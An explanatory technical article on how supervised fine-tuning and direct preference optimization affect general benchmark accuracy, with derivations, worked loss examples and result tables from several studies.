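# Capability loss after preference tuning: what DPO and SFT cost in general benchmark accuracy, and how an over-trained starting checkpoint changes the result

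## What are SFT and DPO, and what counts as a loss of capability?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The longest stage of training, pretraining, adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) until it predicts text from web pages and books well, which produces a base model. Further training, called fine-tuning or post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Two common methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other.

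SFT and DPO both change the weights that store what the model learned in pretraining. Scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning can therefore fall, even when the fine-tuning data is unrelated to those tests. Researchers call a drop from the model's earlier score "forgetting." When the training was meant to make the model behave as people want, they call the lost capability an "alignment tax." The size of the loss depends partly on the method and partly on the starting checkpoint, which is the saved model from which a training stage begins.

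### Supervised fine-tuning

A base model continues a prompt rather than treating it as a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, gives an example. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, the base model GPT-3 produced more story assignments, while InstructGPT, a fine-tuned GPT-3, wrote the story.

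SFT supplies the missing habit through demonstrations. InstructGPT used roughly 13,000 of them, while current systems often use millions, some written by people and some by other models, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide for researchers. The training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right]$$

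Here x is the prompt, y is the example answer, T is the number of tokens in y, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is all the tokens before it. θ is the model's weights, and π_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t}) is the probability that the model with those weights assigns to y_t. D is the data set, 𝔼 is an average over it, and log is the natural logarithm. For example, if the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 to the tokens of a three-token answer, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39 = 2.30, and the probability of the whole answer is 0.1. Training raises that probability. The formula has no term for the original model, so only the length of training and the step size limit how far the weights move from their original values.

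### Direct preference optimization

Demonstrations show an acceptable answer, but not which of two answers is better. The older way to teach the difference is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those comparisons. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then raises the probability of answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a poorly trained one can make the results worse.

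Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from the goal that RLHF already had:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The reward r(x, y) measures how good answer y is. π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually taken from the starting checkpoint. D_KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities are from the reference model's. It is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over answers drawn from the trained model. If the reference gives two possible answers 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. β (beta) is the penalty for each unit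 of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward yields

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where π is that best model and Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, too expensive to estimate in practice. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by adopting the Bradley–Terry model of preference, under which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both rewards contain the same Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is the DPO loss. It is built from the gain g of each answer, which is the answer's log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference:

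$$g_\theta(y)=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

In each pair, y_w is the chosen answer and y_l is the rejected one. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The quantity inside σ is the reward margin, which is β times the difference between the two answers' gains in log-probability over the reference model (chosen minus rejected).

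In an example with one pair and β = 0.1, the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected answer −18. At the first step, the trained model is identical to the reference, so neither log-probability has changed and the margin is 0. σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Some steps later, the trained model gives −18 and −21. The chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected answer has lost 3, a gap of 5. The margin is now 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.622, and the loss is 0.474. The loss depends only on this gap, so it would also be 0.474 if the chosen answer had lost 4 and the rejected answer 9. Each update also shifts the probabilities of answers outside the pair.

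With β = 0.5, the same gap of 5 gives a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.079, so further movement can reduce the loss only slightly. With β = 0.1, the gap has to reach 25 before the loss is that low. A small β therefore allows, and in effect encourages, the model to move further from the reference. The same mechanism appears in the gradient (the direction in which training changes the model's weights). Rafailov and colleagues found that the gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a scaling factor of σ(−margin) for each pair. This factor is 0.5 at the start and shrinks as the model learns to order the pair correctly.

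The original DPO recipe samples both answers in each preference pair from the SFT model that then serves as the reference. Answers sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy data. Many projects instead reuse public preference datasets, whose answers came from other models. When no matching SFT model was available, Rafailov and colleagues first trained a reference model on the chosen answers, so DPO in those cases starts with a round of SFT.

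### The settings that govern how far a model moves

The learning rate multiplies the gradient and so scales each change to the weights. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that it adds to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 LoRA update has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

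These settings can matter as much as the choice of method, so a single DPO run is weak evidence about DPO in general. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran DPO over a grid of learning rates and β values on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the 4-billion-parameter model, chat answers from the best setting would beat those from the worst in an estimated 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons, and the worst settings left the model below its own SFT checkpoint. The best setting for chat was not the best for HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

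Some studies that compare SFT and DPO also include GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, scores them, and trains the model to make answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

### What the benchmarks contain and how they are scored

General benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning that the fine-tuning data did not target. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The model writes no explanation, and the tester counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability as the next token as its answer. Random guessing scores about 25%, the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%,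 and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems designed to test reasoning over several steps. In one problem, a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports that standard solutions take two to eight calculations. It scores the final answer by exact match, so guessing almost never succeeds, but a correct solution can still fail if the scoring program cannot find the number in the text.

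ARC contains multiple-choice science questions from school exams, split into an Easy and a Challenge set, and is scored by accuracy. HellaSwag gives the beginning of a short scene and four continuations, only one of which makes sense. In one item, people are water-skiing behind a boat, and a wrong ending has them fall onto a rock surface. Testers usually compute the probability the model assigns to each ending, often adjusted for length, and count the most probable one as its answer. IFEval tests instruction following with prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas, and the score is the share of instructions the model follows. SFT and DPO often target this skill, so IFEval scores can rise while scores on the other four benchmarks fall.

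### Lost knowledge, lost reasoning and altered behaviour

A lower score can have different causes. The model may have lost knowledge, meaning that no question can elicit a fact it once held. Or it may have lost reasoning, meaning that it still holds the facts but fine-tuning has made it worse at combining or applying them. Hendrycks and colleagues gave an early example of a model failing to apply what it knew. GPT-3 could complete the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations, yet it completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3.

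The remaining possibility is altered behaviour. The fine-tuned model may keep its knowledge and reasoning but refuse, hedge, or answer in a form that the scoring rule does not accept. One way to detect this is to change the prompt without changing the weights. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model, what various medical codes stand for. When asked directly, it scored 54.1%, 23.7 points behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When prompted to work down through the hierarchy of codes first, it scored 71.7% and the gap shrank to 7.5 points. Much of the knowledge it had appeared to lack was already in its weights. The two released models differed in several aspects of their training, so the comparison does not identify which stage made the knowledge hard to reach.

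### The alignment tax, 2021 to 2024

The concern that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones predates DPO. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They tested it without preference tuning, either by placing 14 example conversations with a polite and helpful assistant before each task or by training the model to act as if that text were there. With the conversations in place, small models did worse on two programming tests, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, both interventions lowered accuracy slightly at every size, though changing the test's formatting affected the score far more.

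Ouyang and colleagues then measured the capability lost over a full pipeline. They trained GPT-3 with SFT and then PPO, and compared the results with the original GPT-3. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models in the zero-shot setting, with no solved examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. BLEU measures the overlap between the model's translation and a human one.

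| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |

The difference between the SFT and PPO columns in the table does not measure the effect of PPO alone, because the PPO runs did not start from the models in the SFT column. Those models had 16 epochs of SFT, while the starting checkpoints for PPO had two, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The DROP result also depends on the prompt. When the prompt included a few solved examples, the SFT model scored 35.85 and GPT-3 scored 35.27, so the SFT model's zero-shot fall of almost 12 points looks like a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. The plain PPO model still scored lower with solved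 examples, at 27.78.

The last column shows results after Ouyang and colleagues added updates during PPO that raise the probability of ordinary pretraining text. This recovered much of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, while reducing human preference only a little. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well, and the regressions remained on the 1.3-billion-parameter model even with the penalty's coefficient at 100 times the default.

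A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that whether RLHF raises or lowers benchmark accuracy depends on model size. They averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC. RLHF lowered the average for small models but raised the zero-shot average for the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. The larger models' few-shot average, measured with solved examples in the prompt, did not change. The large models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Bai and colleagues cautioned that the preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have favoured models of that size, and that their question format tended to help large models and hurt small ones. They also observed that reinforcement learning narrows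 the range of a model's likely outputs, so a test with fixed answer choices may offer only answers the model would hardly ever write.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They first fine-tuned it on conversations, then trained it on its own highest-rewarded answers. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and fell later. A simple average of the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better compromise between reward and forgetting than nearly all the other remedies they tried, including LoRA and early stopping. They also noted that DPO caused less forgetting than other RLHF algorithms.

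Studies use different baselines, so two figures for "the alignment tax" may cover different stages of training. Lin and colleagues measured the loss from the instruction-tuned checkpoint, so their figure excludes any capability already lost during SFT. Bai and colleagues compared with the raw language model and had no ordinary SFT stage.

### Percentage points and relative percentages

The unit used to report a loss can be just as misleading. The difference between two accuracies is measured in percentage points. A fall from 70% to 67% is three points, or a relative fall of 4.3%, since 3 is 4.3% of 70. If a model at 60% "lost 5%", it could now score 55% (a fall of five points) or 57% (a relative fall of 5%).

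Losses measured in points and in relative terms can rank benchmarks differently. In the InstructGPT table, going from GPT-3 to plain PPO lowers the SQuADv2 score by 20.62 points and the DROP score by 14.45, but the relative loss is larger on DROP (52% against 32%) because its starting score was lower. On multiple-choice tests with four options, guessing scores 25%, so a fall from 30% to 27% on MMLU is three points, or 10% in relative terms, but removes three fifths of the model's advantage over chance. If a report gives the loss in points and the starting score, readers can calculate the other measures.

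### Two ways to over-train a starting point

"Over-trained" has two meanings in this literature. Applied to an SFT checkpoint, it means the model has made so many passes over its example answers that later training stages, or tasks it was not trained on, suffer. Rising loss on held-out examples is the usual warning sign, but it is not conclusive. Ouyang and colleagues saw that loss worsen after one epoch and still trained for 16, because human ratings kept improving. When a pipeline includes DPO, DPO usually starts from the over-trained SFT checkpoint and also uses a frozen copy of it as the reference model, with β setting how strongly training discourages departure from that reference.

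"Over-trained" can also mean that a model was pretrained on too much ordinary text, often trillions of tokens. Longer pretraining can improve the base model but leave it worse after fine-tuning, a finding called catastrophic overtraining. Someone who runs SFT for too many epochs can easily go back to an earlier checkpoint, but someone who downloads a finished base model seldom has that choice.

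## How much general accuracy does DPO cost?

The measured loss in general accuracy from DPO ranges from more than five points on a five-benchmark average to nothing detectable, and some models score higher afterward. These figures are relative to the checkpoint where DPO started, so they exclude any accuracy lost during earlier SFT.

### Losses in two released assistants

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, ran standard DPO on two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of chat answers that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, and trained a separate model on each of its two parts, helpfulness (43,835 training pairs) and harmlessness (42,537). They updated all the weights for three epochs, with β at 0.1 and a learning rate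 of 5 × 10⁻⁶. HumanEval, in the table below, measures whether the short Python programs a model writes pass tests.

| Benchmark | Llama, start | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, start | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.78 | 66.22 | 65.66 | 73.49 | 73.02 | 73.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.62 | 81.57 | 79.86 | 89.51 | 89.51 | 88.74 |
| GSM8K | 84.91 | 76.27 | 76.57 | 84.08 | 83.85 | 80.74 |
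| HumanEval | 66.46 | 62.80 | 60.98 | 84.15 | 79.27 | 84.15 |
| IFEval | 80.55 | 70.68 | 74.12 | 76.37 | 70.38 | 73.53 |
| Average | 76.86 | 71.51 | 71.44 | 81.52 | 79.21 | 80.03 |

Helpfulness training lowered the Llama model's average score by 5.35 points. GSM8K and IFEval account for about 70% of that drop, and scores on the two multiple-choice tests fell by two to three points each. Training on the same pairs lowered the Qwen model's average by 2.31 points and left its GSM8K score almost unchanged. IFEval scores fell in all four runs.

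In return, the Llama model became somewhat better at ranking answers. Kim and colleagues found that it gave the chosen answer a higher log-probability than the rejected one in 65.40% of held-out helpfulness pairs, up from 61.64%.

Kim and colleagues avoided much of the loss with their selection method, BALIGN, which gives each preference pair a risk score and keeps the 5% with the lowest scores. After training on that subset of the helpfulness data, the Llama model averaged 76.00, 0.86 points below its starting score. Its preference accuracy was 66.25%, slightly better than with the full data.

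Training on a random 5% of the pairs, however, already brought the average back to 74.77. The number of epochs was fixed, so the model received roughly 50 updates instead of 1,030. Most of the recovery therefore came from training less, and careful selection added 1.23 points. About nine tenths of that gain comes from HumanEval, where the two models differ by nine problems out of 164, so repeating the training could easily change it. On the harmlessness data, random selection did almost as well as BALIGN on general benchmarks (75.78 against 75.93), but BALIGN had higher preference accuracy (56.07% against 52.25%).

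### What happens as alignment gets stronger

A single before-and-after comparison measures the accuracy lost at only one strength of training. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) built models whose alignment strength can be changed after training, so the loss can be measured at many strengths. They first fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B base models on UltraChat, a set of conversations. They then placed a copy of each model's bottom layer in front of the original layers, set it to change nothing at first, and trained only this copy with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of answers rated by AI.

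For every token it generates, the resulting model computes two sets of logits, which are the raw scores of all possible next tokens before they become probabilities. One set passes through the new layer and the other bypasses it. The setting λ (lambda) mixes them:

$$h_{\text{mixed}}=\lambda\,h_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{SFT}}$$

At λ = 0 the model is the SFT checkpoint, and at λ = 1 it is the DPO-trained model. Values above 1 extrapolate beyond the DPO-trained model. For example, if the SFT checkpoint gives a token a score of 1.0 and the DPO-trained model gives it 1.5, λ = 2 yields 2.0, which is twice the change DPO made. This approximates training with β divided by λ, so λ = 2 approximates DPO with half the original β.

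The table sets two general benchmarks beside Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality in which another model judges the answers.

| λ | Qwen MMLU | Qwen GSM8K | Qwen Arena-Hard | Llama MMLU | Llama GSM8K | Llama Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT) | 71.39 | 82.22 | 8.3 | 59.78 | 57.01 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 70.80 | 77.75 | 30.5 | 59.80 | 60.05 | 14.0 |
| 1 (DPO) | 70.37 | 72.71 | 45.1 | 59.91 | 60.65 | 24.4 |
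| 1.5 | 70.03 | 68.99 | 50.8 | 60.04 | 57.92 | 29.8 |
| 2 | 69.31 | 65.50 | 50.3 | 60.01 | 54.74 | 34.3 |

DPO itself, measured up to λ = 1, loses Qwen 9.51 points on GSM8K and one point on MMLU. Larger values of λ show the effect of a stronger push in the same direction, and over the whole range the losses reach 16.72 points on GSM8K and about two on MMLU. Past λ = 1.5, Qwen's chat score stops improving while its GSM8K score keeps falling.

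Llama's GSM8K score instead rises by 3.64 points up to λ = 1 and then drops below its starting value, while MMLU barely moves. The full curve suggests that both models lose accuracy once λ is high enough, but that the decline begins at different values of λ. Results from the ordinary DPO models alone would suggest that the same data and method improve arithmetic in one model and badly damage it in the other.

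### Uneven losses on narrow tasks

Losses can also vary widely between tasks within one model. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on material about companies' filings with the US financial regulator, using eight random seeds. The three test tasks, with 160 items each, are narrow and require an exact output format, so the results do not show how much broad knowledge or reasoning a model loses.

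| Task | Required output | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) | Mean change (points) | Range over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Company ticker, section and filing date | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −3.75 to +2.50 |
| Tool call | Function name and its arguments | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −6.25 to −1.88 |
| Routing | One of five category labels | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −45.00 to −16.87 |

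Only extraction counted as preserved in a pre-registered equivalence test. These scores already correct for the first scoring rule, which marked harmless differences in wording as errors. In 35 of the 45 tool-call losses across all seeds, the model named the right function but gave the wrong company ticker.

Yuan also tested each model at several points during training. Routing accuracy fell to 81.6% at a reward margin of about 1 and to 58.7% at about 3, then recovered slightly to 63.6% as the margin grew to nearly 7. Around the low point, the models often invented labels, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, that matched the style of the five allowed labels but were not among them. Invented labels later became rarer, while the share of answers that gave the wrong allowed label kept rising. Because accuracy did not fall steadily as the margin grew, the reward margin alone is a poor measure of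 lost capability.

Yuan modified plain DPO by dividing each answer's log-probability by its length and adding an SFT term that kept the chosen answers likely. LoRA changed only 8 of the model's 32 layers. The 30-point loss on routing therefore occurred despite LoRA and the SFT term, which people often use to limit forgetting. It is unclear whether the SFT term reduced the loss, because there was no run without it.

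### Small changes and gains

Other projects have found much smaller effects. In *RoadMapper* (2026), a study of models that plan research projects, DPO lowered Qwen3-32B's GSM8K score from 79.83% to 78.11% but raised its score on MBPP, a programming test, from 69.56% to 71.90%. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses preference pairs to update a model's factual knowledge. Its preference stage changed a six-benchmark average by +0.2 points on Qwen3, −1.3 on a Llama model and −2.1 on Gemma4. *LSC-DPO* (2026), which tests a modified form of DPO, found no consistent decline from the SFT checkpoint on six benchmarks, although results varied by task and model family.

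The clearest gains come from Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its "Think" models write out long reasoning before they answer. After SFT on about 2.3 million examples, the developers applied DPO to pairs of answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that these pairs improved the models' reasoning beyond what SFT alone could achieve.

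The last column below shows how much each score is estimated to vary when the same model is tested again. AIME is a mathematics competition, MATH is a set of competition-style math problems, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and PopQA tests recall of facts.

| Benchmark | 7B, SFT | 7B, DPO | 32B, SFT | 32B, DPO | Standard deviation between test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 0.54 |
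| LiveCodeBench v3 | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 0.29 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 0.25 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 0.22 |
| PopQA | 20.8 | 24.7 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 0.16 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 0.88 |

The smaller model gained five to seven points on AIME and LiveCodeBench and lost two points on MATH, all changes far larger than the test noise. MMLU scores did not change measurably. IFEval scores fell at both model sizes, as they did in all four of Kim and colleagues' full-data runs.

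Two features of the project favour good results. The preference data covered mathematics and programming, so gains in those areas partly reflect direct training and are weak evidence about untargeted skills. The developers also tuned each stage by running it several times with different settings, so a team that runs DPO once with default settings may do worse.

DPO has also produced gains on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that lost 8.64 points on GSM8K after helpfulness training. *MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) used plain DPO as a baseline for its method and trained four released assistants on 21,828 pairs from UltraFeedback. GSM8K accuracy rose on all four, including from 68.61% to 72.48% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 58.38% to 75.66% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

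The starting scores make these gains hard to interpret. Before any further training, Kim and colleagues measured 84.91% and 84.08% for the same two released models, 16 and 26 points higher than Kim and Lee did. The weights were identical, so the differences must come from the testing procedure. Kim and Lee attribute part of the unusually large GSM8K gain on Qwen2.5-7B to the model giving answers in a format that their scoring program could read. Even after its gain, their Llama model scored lower than the Llama model that Kim and colleagues reported as damaged.

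Training on UltraFeedback can also inflate scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kim and Lee trained on UltraFeedback and found 576 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions word for word among their training prompts. Zhu and colleagues also trained on it, and their models' TruthfulQA scores rose with λ, from 56.37 to 61.05 for Qwen. Such a rise is weak evidence of general improvement, and it can hide losses on other benchmarks when a study reports only an average.

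### Why the results differ

These studies all differ from one another in more than one respect, so comparisons within a study are more informative than comparisons between studies. The best evidence on preference data comes from Kim and colleagues, who divided HH-RLHF into five equal groups and trained a separate Llama model on each. They sorted the pairs by how strongly the reference model already favoured one answer, measured as the difference in average log-probability per token. They treated a strong preference in either direction as risky, especially one for the chosen answer. The model trained on the lowest-risk group lost 0.08 points of general accuracy, and the model trained on the highest-risk group lost 3.48.

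The groups were equal in size, so the amount of training cannot explain that difference. The pairs that caused the largest losses in general accuracy were also among the least useful, raising preference accuracy by only 1.75 points, compared with 3.33 for the safest group. Sorting pairs by the difference in length between their two answers gave a weaker pattern, with losses of 0.38 points in the lowest-risk group and 2.19 in the highest. Vocabulary overlap with the general benchmarks did not predict forgetting.

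The starting model matters too, but its family doesn't reliably indicate how much accuracy it will lose. Llama lost more than Qwen in Kim and colleagues' runs, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' runs Qwen lost 9.51 points on GSM8K and Llama gained. The model's starting score fits the results better. In the full-data DPO runs from these two groups, *RoadMapper*, and Kim and Lee, the GSM8K score fell whenever it started at about 80% or higher and rose whenever it started below 70%.

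One plausible reason is that a low starting score often understates a model's ability, and DPO can bring out some of what the test missed. The results in *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project on models for statistics, fit this explanation. DPO substantially restored GSM8K and ARC scores in two models that earlier SFT had weakened, but it slightly lowered the GSM8K score of a third. However, the pattern is based on about a dozen runs, and differences in test procedure explain part of it.

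The λ curve and the random 5% of HH-RLHF both suggest that lighter training usually reduces accuracy less. You can't judge how strong a run was from β alone. Kim and Lee used a β ten times smaller than Kim and colleagues did, which should let the model move further from its starting point, and made more than twice as many updates to the same Llama model, yet its GSM8K score rose. They trained with LoRA and on different data, either of which could have offset the smaller β. The learning rate can also matter more than the other settings. When Zhu and colleagues applied DPO to all of Qwen2.5-7B's weights with β at 0.005, raising the learning rate tenfold cut its Arena-Hard score from 46.7 to 9.7.

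How closely a task resembles the preference data explains some of the remaining variation. UltraFeedback contains only single questions and answers, and Zhu and colleagues found that their Qwen model got worse at follow-up questions as λ rose. Its score on the second turn of MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, fell from 7.01 at λ = 0 to 5.58 at λ = 2, although its first-turn score improved. In one case, the model solved a puzzle about coloured cars in a car park, but when asked to list the car colours from last to first, it listed popular car colours in general. It answered correctly once the question mentioned the puzzle passage. After a second epoch of SFT on multi-turn conversations, a Qwen model scored 7.06 on the second turn at λ = 2.

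Yuan's results on three tasks show that the topic and coverage of the training data are not enough to predict a loss. Accuracy fell on tool calls, which appeared in 171 of the 549 training pairs, but not on extraction, which appeared in none. Yuan suggests that the form of the answers matters more. In most pairs, the preferred answer was a long analysis of about 200 words, and routing, which requires a single label, is the task least like that. But extraction also shared companies and filing sections with the training data, which may have protected its accuracy, and three tasks are too few to separate the two explanations.

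## Does SFT cost more than DPO under the same conditions?

Two studies from 2026 ran both SFT and DPO from the same starting models. In one, SFT caused about five times as much forgetting as DPO. In the other, neither method changed average accuracy on general benchmarks by more than a quarter of a point. Differences in the amount of training, the models and the tests explain much of the conflict.

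### A broad comparison on seven released models

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, adapted each of seven instruction-tuned models to legal work and, in separate runs, to medicine, using SFT alone, DPO alone, or SFT followed by DPO. The models were Qwen 3 (4, 14 and 80 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 and 3.3 (8 and 70 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion). The SFT data had 60,000 examples, half of them from the target domain. The DPO data had 126,000 preference pairs, 40% from the target domain. The rest was general material such as chat, reasoning and code. Every stage made one pass through its data.

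Their test suite, also called CapTrack, draws on 28 benchmarks and treats any harmful drift from the released model as forgetting, even when accuracy holds up. It covers three groups of abilities:

- what a model can do when prompted well, including knowledge, reasoning and work in other languages;
- what it does by default, such as how often it refuses and how long its answers are;
- how reliably it carries out instructions, including output formats, tool use and conversations with several turns.

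CapTrack reports losses as relative changes from the released model's score. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that this makes models with high starting scores look more stable.

SFT caused the largest losses in all three groups and in both domains. DPO alone caused much smaller ones, and DPO after SFT recovered part of what SFT had lost. Some of the losses would not have shown up on general benchmarks alone. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

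The two methods used different amounts of data in the main runs, so Thede and colleagues added a check in which both had the same number of training examples, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size. SFT lost 12.66%. The paper gives two DPO losses for comparison, 2.71% and 2.43%, without labelling them, though its wording suggests that 2.71% is from the matched run and 2.43% from the original one. Either way, the SFT loss is about five times as large. That ratio may overstate the typical gap, because the paper describes the DPO loss as an average across models but the SFT loss as "up to" 12.66%.

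The data were matched in amount and topic, but SFT and DPO still used different texts. Part of the gap could therefore come from the answers in those texts rather than from the training method.

### Which abilities SFT weakened, and in which models

The table shows relative changes after SFT on legal data, averaged over the models in each family. "Coverage" is the share of a reference answer's main points that the model's answer includes.

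| Ability | Qwen (%) | Llama (%) | Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills, including mathematics and code | stable | −4.3 | −11.3 |
| Instruction following | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |
| Consistency over several turns | mild loss | −16.6 | −10.2 |
| Coverage | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Length of answers | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |

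The largest changes are in style. Shorter and plainer answers may only reflect the SFT data, and some users would prefer them. The 12.66% average above includes such changes, so it does not measure loss of general benchmark accuracy.

Some changes in refusals are just as hard to judge. Thede and colleagues removed the final question from a set of long prompts and measured how often the model still tried to answer. After SFT, that rate fell by 54.9% for Gemma and 17.5% for Llama, but refusing may be the better behaviour when a prompt contains no question.

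The losses in knowledge and reasoning were smaller, but still larger after SFT than after DPO. SFT lowered Llama's reasoning score by 8.2% and the number of reasoning steps in its answers by 13.6%, while DPO lowered the score by 1.2%. DPO left knowledge and skills largely intact, whereas SFT reduced them, mostly in mathematics and code. SFT also lowered the combined score on HellaSwag and WinoGrande (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to) by 6.3% for Llama and 1.9% for Gemma.

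Accuracy fell most on multilingual tests with both methods, by up to 29.4% for Llama after SFT and about 9% after DPO. Gemma was largely unaffected.

DPO also lowered Llama's score for refusing unsafe requests by 7.1% and Qwen's score for using tools by 5.3%. Larger models did not consistently lose less capability than smaller ones under either method.

### Could the learning rates explain the gap?

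In the main runs, Thede and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher for SFT (1 × 10⁻⁶) than for DPO (2 × 10⁻⁷), so that both methods would improve performance in the target domain by similar amounts. This is a reasonable basis for comparison, since one method could otherwise show less forgetting only because it had learned less.

The balance was only rough. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, DPO raised scores by an average of 4.3% across the seven models and SFT by 2.3%, so DPO produced the larger gain there with less forgetting. On PubMed Causal, which tests whether a model can tell if a medical text describes a cause or only a correlation, SFT did better than DPO on all seven models.

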